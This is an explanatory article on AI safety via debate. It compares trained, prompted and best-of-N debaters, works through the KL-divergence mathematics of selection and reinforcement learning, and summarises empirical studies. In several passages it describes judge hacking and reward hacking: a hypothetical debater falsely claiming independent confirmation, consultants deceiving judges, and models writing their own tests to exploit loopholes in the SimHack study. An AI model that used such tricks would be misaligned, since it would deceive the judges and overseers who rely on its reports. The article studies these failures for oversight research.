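# Trained, Prompted and Best-of-N Debaters in Language-Model Studies of AI Debate

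## Debate as a training proposal, and how experiments produce debaters

AI safety via debate is a proposed method of training AI systems to answer questions when human supervisors cannot check the answers on their own. Two copies of a model argue in front of a judge, the judge picks a winner, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights to make the winning copy's behaviour more frequent. Irving, Christiano and Amodei described the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while at OpenAI. It belongs to scalable oversight, which is research on how to supervise systems that know more or can do more than the supervisor. "Multi-agent debate" is a different method, which *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines as several models comparing and revising their answers and then voting on a joint one, without a judge.

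Most published experiments with language models leave out the training. The research group Arcadia Alignment (2026) observes that public work to date mostly treats debate as an evaluation protocol, testing whether a debate helps a judge reach better verdicts. The debaters are existing models instructed to argue, sometimes with a filter that keeps only their most convincing arguments. The 2018 argument, however, applies only to players that training has already brought close to the best possible play, so the way an experiment produces its debaters limits what its results can show about the proposal.

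### The game and the case for honesty

In a debate, both players see a question and each states an answer. The two answers may be the same. The players then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and chooses the winner, following an instruction such as to pick the player who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and each player tries only to maximise its own chance of winning. The same model plays both sides (self-play), which keeps the players evenly matched and gives each a harder opponent as training goes on.

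Irving and colleagues use the choice of a holiday to show why an opponent is useful. Alice recommends Alaska. A judge who hears only that cannot tell whether a better destination exists, so Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The players follow one line of dispute to a statement the judge can assess, instead of listing every consideration for and against each place. A player who abandons that line, for example by switching to Hawaii, loses.

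The method depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a player who lies faces an opponent with an incentive to expose the lie, and training steers both copies away from lying. Irving and colleagues hoped that at every Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, both players would tell the truth as convincingly as they could. They considered the claim an empirical one that might hold for some tasks and judges but not others.

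The theoretical support for debate comes from computational complexity. In this analysis, the human judge is replaced by an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. If a single model supplies an answer with supporting evidence x, and H checks it, the pair can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), the class NP. Adding an opponent who may raise any objection y changes the form to ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some x survives every objection. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle all problems in PSPACE, the class that a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory.

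Counting primes shows how this works. Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number x and how many lie below x/2. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the two halves must also be false, and Bob names that half. Alice splits it again, Bob again names the false part, and they soon disagree about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check. The judge never has to count the primes. But this works only if Bob names a false half every time. If he picks the wrong one, the judge won't catch Alice's lie. The theorem assumes optimal play, which Irving and colleagues expected self-play training to approximate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, state that the theory therefore guarantees accurate supervision only when the debaters have been trained to convergence on the judge's signal.

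The procedure produces a trained model, and its users never need to see a debate. One of the 2018 paper's sample questions is whether to interview a job applicant, given her résumé. During training, two copies of the model would argue about such questions. Afterwards the model can just answer them, because, as Irving and colleagues note, the game can stop once the players have stated their answers. Researchers can also run a debate on each new question and take the judge's verdict as the output. Most experiments have measured this second use.

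The 2018 paper's only reported experiment did not train debaters either. It used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole image, each claimed a digit, and they took turns revealing single pixels to a judge that saw nothing else. The players had no learned policy. They chose each move by Monte Carlo tree search, simulating 10,000 continuations and consulting the judge directly. Irving and colleagues trained only the judge, and they decided in advance which player was honest and which was the liar. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 88.9% from six pixels revealed in a debate where the liar had to commit to one false digit. These results are good evidence about near-optimal play in a tiny game, but because no debater was trained, they don't show whether gradient descent would find such play.

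### One question, put to three kinds of debater

The standard test for language models has been a reading task. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) contains 6,737 multiple-choice questions about English texts that average about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read). For the harder half of the questions, most annotators given 45 seconds to skim the text chose a wrong answer. Readers with unlimited time reached 93.5% accuracy on the whole set. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) turned this task into a debate by hiding the text from the judge. The debaters read the story and may show the judge short excerpts. The judge chooses between two of the four original options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The stories are mostly old science fiction, so general knowledge gives the judge almost no help.

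Hiding the passage from the judge stands in for a gap in ability. Irving and colleagues had suggested using a debater that knows more than the judge, rather than one that thinks better, while models were still mostly weaker than people. The judge then depends on the debaters' quotations from the passage. In the studies with model debaters, a program checks each quotation against the text, and the judge is told to trust only those that match. Khan, Hughes and colleagues caution in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) that without such a tool, a debater could invent a story in which its answer was right, and the judge would have no way to find out.

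One question in QuALITY is "What is Russell's greatest fear?" The correct option is being lost and alone. Suppose the debate pairs it with a wrong option, losing his mind, and a debater has to argue for that one.

A prompted debater is an existing model that receives the passage, the question and an instruction to defend the answer "losing his mind". It writes an argument, which goes to the judge. Only the wording of the instruction pushes the model towards winning.

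A best-of-N debater starts from the same model and the same instruction, but the experimenter samples several arguments and keeps the one that a judge or another scorer rates highest. With N = 4, the scorer might put the probability of "losing his mind" at 30% given the first argument, 45% given the second, 70% given the third and 40% given the fourth, so the judge in the debate reads only the third. The model's weights don't change, so the debater can offer only arguments that the model could already produce occasionally.

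A trained debater is a model whose weights have been updated based on its wins and losses in debates. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, reports an early case from the AI company Anthropic. One model writes an argument for each of two answers, and the judge scores the answers. The argument for the higher-scoring answer earns a reward equal to the difference in scores, and the other argument earns the negative of that amount. The model's weights are updated after each question, and after enough updates it argues differently about every story, including stories that weren't used in training. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, also trained debaters on QuALITY.

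### Who chooses the answer

In all three versions of the Russell example, the debater defends an assigned side, an answer it must argue for whether right or wrong. Assigning sides guarantees a disagreement and makes experiments easy to score. In the 2018 game, however, players choose their own answers and may agree. Irving and colleagues counted this freedom among their reasons for optimism, under the heading "No one is forced to lie". The difference matters more once training begins, because a model that learns to win from assigned sides learns to argue for whatever answer it receives, and none of its reward depends on choosing the right one.

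In other designs, a proposer gives its own answer to the question and a critic assesses or attacks it. Asked about Russell, the proposer might say "being lost and alone", the critic might object that a passage late in the story supports a different answer, and the judge would decide whether the proposer's answer is correct. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trains a model this way on mathematics problems, calling the roles generator and critic. In this design, a reward for winning can teach the model to answer better, which is the aim of the original proposal.

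Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, one model or person argues to the judge with no opponent, for the correct answer half the time and for the wrong one the other half. They meant it to represent the worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (training models on people's ratings), in which raters cannot tell true from false and so reward whatever sounds true. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues concede that consultancy is probably easy to beat, because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

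Training studies can use sharper comparisons. Debate with a model judge is a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model judge supplies the reward. Its natural baseline is the same training without the critic. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check against the true answer supplies the reward. Debate is unnecessary where such a check exists, so RLVR serves as an approximate ceiling.

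### Judge accuracy and proposer accuracy

Judge accuracy is how often the judge's verdict is correct. Khan and colleagues define it over matches between two copies of the same debater D before a judge J, written α(D, J) = α(D, D, J). For consultancy, they average a run in which the consultant defends the first answer and a run in which it defends the second, giving α(D, J) = ½[α(D, –, J) + α(–, D, J)]. Proposer accuracy is how often the proposer's answer is correct, regardless of the judge's verdict. It can't be measured when sides are assigned, because the experimenter has already decided that half the answers will be wrong.

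The two can move in opposite directions. Take 100 questions and some invented figures:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers from the proposer | 60 | 75 |
| Correct answers that the judge accepts | 50 | 40 |
| Wrong answers that the judge rejects | 30 | 22 |
| Judge accuracy | 80% | 62% |
| Proposer accuracy | 60% | 75% |

In this example the critic has learned to make correct answers look faulty, and the judge now rejects 35 of them, up from 10. This is judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a trained system raises its score in a way its designers did not intend. The proposer still improves. After training, a correct answer wins 40 times out of 75 (53%), while a wrong one wins 3 times out of 25 (12%). Because correct answers still win more often, reinforcement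 learning still pushes the proposer towards them.

That run would be a failure if the plan was to use the judge's verdicts, but it might be a success if the judge was going to be discarded and the proposer kept. Even then, a critic that keeps improving could close the gap between 53% and 12% and leave the proposer with nothing to learn from. Readers cannot distinguish these cases when an experiment reports only judge accuracy.

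### Why researchers left the training out

The most obvious reason was the resources that training requires. Radhakrishnan describes the inference-only experiments, which leave the model's weights unchanged, as a way to reduce the risk of later reinforcement learning that would be resource-intensive and slow. He first wanted to see that the model could argue sensibly for both right and wrong answers, and that choosing the best of more samples made it win more often. The model met both conditions, and training followed. Debate also requires more resources than ordinary reinforcement learning. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems, so debate took more steps than the baseline to reach its best accuracy. Using separate weights for the two roles would have doubled the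 memory needed.

Models were also poor debaters. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had ignored their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds, so Radhakrishnan reduced the debate to a pair of opening statements, with neither side seeing the other's. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the debater, they found no difference between debate and consultancy. They suggested that the model might not yet argue or deceive as well as a person, but allowed that their prompts might be at fault. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a model already shows at least occasionally, so it has little to strengthen in a model that never answers its opponent.

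Kenton, Siegel and colleagues thought it sensible to check how debate performs at inference before training on it, and their study took about five million model calls even without training. Khan and colleagues also left fine-tuning through debate to later research. This order is reasonable as long as nobody treats the inference results as a test of debate as a training method. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues wrote that win rates among prompted models give little evidence about how well debate would work for training, because the safety properties that matter belong to the equilibria that training produces.

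## How selecting among samples differs from training

Best-of-N sampling is the closest most debate studies have come to training. Like training, it pushes a debater towards arguments that win, and researchers can use it with a model whose weights they cannot change. But selection can make a debater's arguments only somewhat different from those the model ordinarily produces. Training can change them much more, and may also teach the model to argue in ways it never did before.

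### Best-of-N as a policy

A policy is a rule that gives each possible output a probability. A language model is a policy, and so is the same model with a best-of-N filter attached. Suppose a model has a pool of N possible answers, all equally likely, which a judge has ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best). The filter draws n answers, with repeats allowed, and keeps the highest-ranked one. That answer has rank r or lower only if all n draws do, which happens with probability (r/N)^n. Subtracting the probability that all n draws rank below r leaves the probability of picking exactly rank r:

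P(r) = (r/N)^n − ((r−1)/N)^n

With a pool of N = 10 answers and n = 4 draws, the filter picks the top answer with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, compared with 10% for a single draw. It picks the second-best answer 25% of the time, the third-best 17%, and one of the bottom five 6%. With n = 20, the probability of picking the top answer rises to 88%. Arcadia Alignment uses this formula to compute the effect of different values of n from one fixed pool of samples.

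The usual measure of how far a new policy q has moved from the original policy p is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over the outputs y of the new policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical. For best-of-n, researchers commonly use the expression

log n − (n−1)/n

With natural logarithms, the expression gives 1.40 for n = 10, 1.84 for n = 16 and 2.05 for n = 20. Much of the earlier literature treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound, exact only in the limit where the model never produces the same output twice. If no output has a probability above δ, the true divergence is at most 2n(n−1)δ below the bound. For n = 16 and δ of one in a million, the gap is less than 0.0005.

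Long arguments usually meet this condition, but short answers may not. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n soon picks the better one almost every time, and the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), however large n is. In the pool of ten answers above, the true divergence for n = 4 is 0.63 and the bound is 0.64.

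Best-of-n selection can make an output at most n times as likely as it was before, because the output still has to appear in one of the n draws. This limit matters most for rare behaviour.

### The optimum under reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning often maximises the average reward minus a penalty, which is a constant β multiplied by the KL divergence from the original model. A small β lets training move the model a long way. For a fixed reward, the best possible policy has a closed form, which Beirami and colleagues set beside best-of-n:

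p*(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(reward(y)/β)

Here p(y) is the original probability of output y. This formula depends on how far apart the rewards are, whereas best-of-n depends only on how the judge ranks the outputs. Best-of-n can also multiply an output's probability by at most n, a limit this formula doesn't have.

Suppose a debater arguing about Russell's greatest fear tells the judge, once in 10,000 samples, that an independent reader has already confirmed its answer. This trick always persuades the judge, so an argument that uses it earns a reward of 1 and any other argument earns 0. Best-of-16 selects an argument with the trick whenever at least one of the 16 samples contains it, which happens in 1 − 0.9999¹⁶ of cases, or about 0.16%. An experimenter who read several hundred best-of-16 debates would probably never see it.

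With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the trick's weight by e¹⁰, about 22,000. Its weight becomes 0.0001 × 22,026 ≈ 2.2, while all the other arguments together keep a weight of about 1. The optimal policy therefore uses the trick in 2.2/3.2 of its arguments, or about 69%. The result depends heavily on the trick's original frequency and on β:

| Original frequency of the trick | Best-of-16 | Optimum with β = 0.2 | Optimum with β = 0.1 |
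|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 1.5% | 69% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 0.015% | 2.2% |

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a theoretical result that best-of-n is asymptotically equivalent to reinforcement learning with a limit on KL divergence. This example is consistent with that result, because the equivalence concerns policies that have moved equally far from the original. The 69% policy has a divergence of about 5.7, while best-of-16 cannot exceed 1.84. Best-of-n could also reach 69%, but it would need about 11,600 samples for every argument.

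The formula gives the optimum, which a real training run may never reach. Training can reward the trick only after sampling it. If each training step draws 512 arguments, a trick that occurs in 1 in 10,000 arguments appears in about one step in twenty, so it will almost certainly appear in a run of 100 steps. A trick that occurs in 1 in 10 million has only a 0.5% chance of appearing in the same run. The formula also assumes a fixed reward, which in a debate means that neither the judge nor the opponent changes.

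### How true quality rises and then falls

Persuasive tricks are a problem because the judge's score is an imperfect measure of what researchers want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when best-of-n and reinforcement learning optimise such a score. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model (a model that scores answers) and treated its scores, which they called "gold", as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences, and optimised a GPT-3-series language model against these proxies.

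Under both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β in these curves are fitted separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to the penalty above. The α term captures the early gain, and the β term captures the later loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at log d = α/β − 1 for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its advance prediction for n = 60,000.

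Reinforcement learning produced a far larger KL divergence from the original model than best-of-n did for the same change in scores. Best-of-n stays close to the original model, and its divergence grows roughly with log n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the model produced by the previous one, and without a penalty on divergence, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The same KL divergence therefore represents different amounts of optimisation in the two methods.

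Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two scores and reached a higher peak gold score. Arcadia Alignment relies on this similarity when it uses best-of-N to study debate. It expects the slope of accuracy against win rate to carry over to training better than the final level does, because training moves further along the curve.

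That is a reasonable guess, but the evidence comes from a setup where a fixed scorer grades one model's answers and there is no opponent. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. A trained debater that has learned to mislead a particular judge may be such a model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the gain in true quality grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Once K passes about log M, further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Even squaring the number of comparisons raises the attainable gain by a factor of at most √2. The curve fitted both best-of-N and policy tilting, which reweights a model's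 outputs according to their scores.

### How well selection predicts training

A judge that works well for best-of-N selection may not work well for training. Suppose two judges score the four Russell arguments from the earlier best-of-4 example. One gives them 30, 45, 70 and 40, and the other gives them 50.0, 50.2, 50.3 and 50.1. Both judges rank the arguments in the same order, so best-of-4 keeps the third argument in either case. But the second judge's scores barely differ, so they give gradient training a much weaker signal.

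Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a general version of this point. The training time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance in reward among the model's likely outputs. If that variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time increases tenfold. Training with a reward model that ranks every pair of outputs correctly can therefore be slower than training with an inaccurate one. The same reward model can also give widely varying rewards to one language model's outputs and nearly equal rewards to another's, so a judge that suits one debater may not suit another.

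Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found a similar gap in practice. They scored 113 reward models on a benchmark, then used each one to pick the best of 16 answers on tasks such as mathematics and coding. Benchmark scores correlated strongly with the quality of the picks (r = 0.87). They also used 17 reward models to train a language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In training, low benchmark scores predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results. Some high scorers failed to improve the trained model, particularly those built from a different base model than the model being trained.

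Selection can also outperform training. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) found that when the metric used to evaluate an image generator also picks the best of N samples, the gains from reinforcement learning shrink or reverse as N grows. Concurrent work cited in the paper found the same. A debate judge picks much less reliably than this metric, so the result gives an upper limit on what selection might achieve in debate.

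For safety, it matters more whether early samples predict when a model will start exploiting its reward. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied this in *SimHack*, using programming problems whose automatic checks had loopholes. In one version, the model could write its own tests and pass those instead. They collected 325 training runs on Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and recorded the first step at which at least half of the sampled solutions were hacks.

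The hacking rate before training did not determine when a model reached the halfway point. Some models that hacked more often at the start took much longer to reach it, and some that rarely hacked reached it quickly. The learning rate, the order of problems and the number of samples per problem all changed the timing. Drawing more samples could bring hacking forward because the model found rare hacks sooner. Putting easy problems first also brought it forward in these experiments.

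Deng and colleagues could still predict the timing, but they needed some training runs. Their simulator learned from ten runs of the smaller model, and its estimate of the typical onset in the larger model's runs was off by 11%. This approach might suit debate, where a few short training runs with small models could show more about the course of training than many samples from an untrained model.

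### Whether training adds new behaviour

If training only made a model's existing outputs more or less frequent, a large enough sample from the original model would include everything the trained model could produce. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) summarises an influential finding by Yue and colleagues that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers improved pass@1, but the original model scored higher when k was large. The original model could already solve the problems occasionally, and training made those solutions more frequent while reducing variety.

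Later results are mixed and depend heavily on the starting model and the reward. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) tested models on grade-school mathematics. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32, which suggests that it broadened what the model could do. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning mostly sharpened existing behaviour. Debate researchers usually start from models that are already fine-tuned, so sharpening is the more likely outcome for them.

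*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) studied a behaviour that a small model showed only about 0.5% of the time. Training failed with a sparse reward, given only for complete success. With a dense reward, which gave accurate credit for partial progress, the rate rose to nearly 50%. A debater normally gets one verdict at the end of a debate, so its reward is closer to the sparse kind. The Russell trick was fifty times rarer than this behaviour, and a real run might well fail to learn it despite the 69% optimum. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when only outcomes are rewarded, improving substantially on the base model can require exponentially many reward queries in the worst case.

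Sharpening a model, which means making it favour its likeliest answers more strongly, does not always reproduce the effect of training, even when the changes are small. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 10.00% to 19.32%. The experimenters then generated answers from the original model, but substituted the trained model's first-choice token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Power sampling, a way of sharpening the original model, did not consistently recover the gain.

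The strongest evidence that training adds new abilities comes from tasks with several turns. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that trained models kept outperforming their base models as the number of attempts grew. This held for three training algorithms and several base models, on tasks that included a navigation game and multi-turn programming. Debates with several rounds resemble these tasks more than they resemble answering a single mathematics question, because each statement has to respond to what came before.

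Training could produce strategies that almost never appear in the original model's samples. Suppose a winning strategy needs two unusual moves, each of which the model makes once in 1,000 attempts. If the moves are independent, the model makes both once in a million attempts, so best-of-16 will almost never find the combination. But if the first move alone slightly raises the win rate, training can make it routine. The full combination then appears about once in 1,000 attempts, and training can reinforce it too.

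These findings complicate Arcadia Alignment's claim that success under best-of-N is necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning to work with a given set of debate rules. Such success is clearly not sufficient, but it is less certain that it is necessary, because a critic that never finds a decisive objection in 50 samples might learn to find one over many updates. Failure under best-of-N is still a good reason to doubt a design, especially when the reward is sparse, but it does not rule the design out.

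### Three kinds of inference-only experiment

Experiments that leave the weights unchanged can be divided by how much optimisation they apply.

The simplest experiments run debates with prompted models, before any debate training, and measure how often the judge is right or how strongly the proposer's reward correlates with the correctness of its answer. If correct answers don't earn more reward on average, the first training updates will not favour them. These measurements can therefore expose a bad prompt or an unsuitable judge before anyone spends money on training. They show how training is likely to begin, but very little about where it will end. They also depend heavily on the wording of the prompts, whose influence may fade during a long run.

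Researchers can apply some optimisation by drawing many arguments and either keeping the best or reweighting them with the exponential formula for the KL-penalised optimum. This can show whether more pressure to win makes answers better or only more persuasive, and researchers can vary the pressure on each player separately. The method works for behaviour that the original model shows reasonably often. For rare behaviour, the number of samples needed rises quickly and the estimates become noisy, because one or two samples may carry most of the weight. In the example above, there would be about a 90% chance that none of 1,000 arguments used the trick.

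In-context reinforcement learning and prompt optimisation search more actively than ordinary sampling. In-context reinforcement learning shows the model its earlier arguments with their scores, and the model tries to do better. In prompt optimisation, the experimenter or another model rewrites the instructions until the debater wins more often. Either method may uncover a strategy that sampling would miss, so both are useful for finding weaknesses in a judge. But a model that reads its own scores can reason explicitly about how to persuade the judge, whereas gradient training can strengthen a winning phrase without any such reasoning. The weaknesses these two methods find are real, but training may never find them, or may find different ones first.

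### What selection cannot show

Some effects of training remain out of reach however many samples researchers draw from the original model.

Best-of-N treats every question separately, so a choice made on one story has no effect on the next. Training updates a single set of weights used for all of them. If a confident closing sentence sways the judge on every story, each win makes the debater more likely to use one on other stories, and it can come to do so routinely. Arcadia Alignment says its method might miss such "universal judge-hacking". Deng and colleagues observed a similar effect in programming, where rewarding a hack on one problem could increase hacking on others. In one of their environments, solutions written only for the visible test cases were rare among those that exploited the loophole, but they eventually dominated training.

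Best-of-N selection only picks from samples the original model produced, so it cannot add new behaviour. If training teaches a debater to plan an argument over several rounds, no selection from the original model's samples will show that skill.

Selection also has no equivalent of training time, so raising n from 10 to 20 makes the filter stricter but does not correspond to moving to a later step in a training run. A real run can improve for a while and then collapse, and two runs with identical settings can develop differently because they sampled different outputs. When Deng and colleagues used five real runs to estimate when hacking typically began in other runs with the same settings, the average error was still 24%. In debate, training two players at once adds another source of instability.

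Finally, a trained opponent adapts. If the debater defending "losing his mind" starts winning with one misleading quotation, the other side's replies under best-of-N still come from a model that was never trained against this tactic. Nested best-of-N lets both players choose from their own samples, but the underlying models don't change. In self-play, the opponent can learn to expose the trick by quoting the next sentence, and the first debater then has to find something else. This may push both players towards honest arguments, which was the hope behind the 2018 proposal, or it may lead them through a series of new tricks.

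## Studies with prompted debaters

Experiments with prompted debaters show how well debates between current models inform a judge, but not how training would change the debaters. They take little enough compute that researchers can compare many tasks and judges. The results depend heavily on what the judge can work out without the debate.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Early studies with language models relied almost entirely on QuALITY, where the judge is at a disadvantage only because it can't see the story. In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind added eight other tasks and took 128 questions from each. In three of the nine tasks, the debaters can see a text that the judge can't. Another five, which include school mathematics, formal logic and graduate-level science, use text-only questions and give the judge and debaters the same information. The ninth uses images,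 which the judge also sees. The debaters in the main experiments were Gemini Pro 1.5. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker models: Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B. All these models are now several generations old.

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy throughout, but results varied against the harder baseline of the judge answering alone. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, although all the judges did better when they could read the text themselves. On text-only questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 gained slightly from debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant change, and Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 became less accurate.

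Kenton, Siegel and colleagues read 12 logic debates that their strongest judge had decided wrongly, and traced 11 of the errors to the judge's faulty logic. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument. In training, such a verdict would penalise a correct refutation. The researchers suspected that judges were unused to debates, because developers mostly fine-tune models to answer questions directly.

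They also examined open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it prefers and its opponent argues for the other. They reused the existing debates instead of running new ones, and treated the debater defending the answer the model gives when asked the question directly as the one that had chosen its side. That answer was correct for 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the text-only questions and 71% of the image questions.

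In the matching version of consultancy, where the consultant also argues for its preferred answer, the judge was about as easily convinced by wrong choices as by right ones. With an opponent, the judge rejected many more of the wrong choices, though also more of the right ones. This is probably the study's most useful result for training, because the reward has to favour right answers. But the wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, and the debaters had no practice defending them.

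In the main debates, Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote four versions of each turn and picked one as the most persuasive. Selected arguments won more often, but judge accuracy was not substantially lower when debaters used a single unselected version. Across models, judges were slightly more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, mainly on the hidden-text tasks. Khan and colleagues had found a stronger relationship on QuALITY alone.

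Kenton, Siegel and colleagues called the lack of benefit from selection "a mildly negative sign" for debate as a training method. They said the same about their finding that three rounds helped the judge no more than one, but added that trained debaters might learn to use the later rounds better. They considered training debaters on the judge's verdicts the most immediate next step.

### Debaters that argue badly

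When prompted debaters fail to help a judge, the debaters may be at fault rather than the idea of debate. Michael and colleagues could check this because they ran the same task with people and with GPT-4 in the debating roles. Most of the human debaters came from New York University's debate team. People judged all 413 sessions, with these results:

| Who argued | Judge accuracy in debate | Judge accuracy in consultancy |
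|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

Adding an opponent raised judges' accuracy by ten points when the debaters were people but made no difference when they were GPT-4. GPT-4 debates gave the judge much less evidence, with about 127 characters of new quotation per round compared with 362 in human debates, and 35% of the text GPT-4 quoted had already appeared. Judges also rated GPT-4 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with its opponent's arguments, compared with 2.5 for people.

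GPT-4 was also bad at deceiving judges. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Human consultants defending the wrong answer deceived the judge in 40% of sessions. Consultancy with GPT-4 therefore looked safe partly because the consultant rarely deceived judges, and training a consultant to persuade would probably remove that protection.

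Michael and colleagues found that judges were more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy when skilled people argued instead of GPT-4. They took some encouragement from this, because it suggests that debate may work better as models learn to argue. The evidence for this trend is thin, because the GPT-4 results did not differ significantly from the human ones. Michael and colleagues also warned that their human debaters may have missed dishonest strategies that would make debate fail, and that finding them would take more optimisation pressure.

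Newer models argue much better than GPT-4 did in 2023. But developers train commercial models to be honest, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues noted that this may hamper a debater told to defend a wrong answer. Debates between prompted models may therefore look safer than debates between models trained to win.

### When a critic helps the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tried to explain why debate helps some judges and not others. A proposer wrote its own solution to a problem, and a critic decided whether to agree with it. A weaker judge then saw the problem, the solution and the debate, and decided whether the solution was correct. They used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid.

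Their baseline was a consultancy in which the proposer defends its own solution and no critic responds. This is a fairer comparison than the usual one because the consultant never has to defend an answer it would reject.

They scored judges by macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, and macro-F1 averages the F1 for correct solutions and the F1 for incorrect ones. Macro-F1 is low for a judge that accepts every solution. If 70% of solutions are correct, such a judge is 70% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 41% because its F1 for incorrect solutions is zero.

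Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of a debater model with a judge. They also had another model review a sample of the judges' correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own:

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate, in points (95% interval) | Judge did its own checking: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% → 98% |
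| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% → 53% |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, so the gains on the three successful pairings range from about 7 to 16 points.

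According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the two pairings that showed no gain. The critics were not meaningfully better than the judges, and the judges did less checking once a critic had spoken. In all five pairings the debater model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone was not enough for debate to help.

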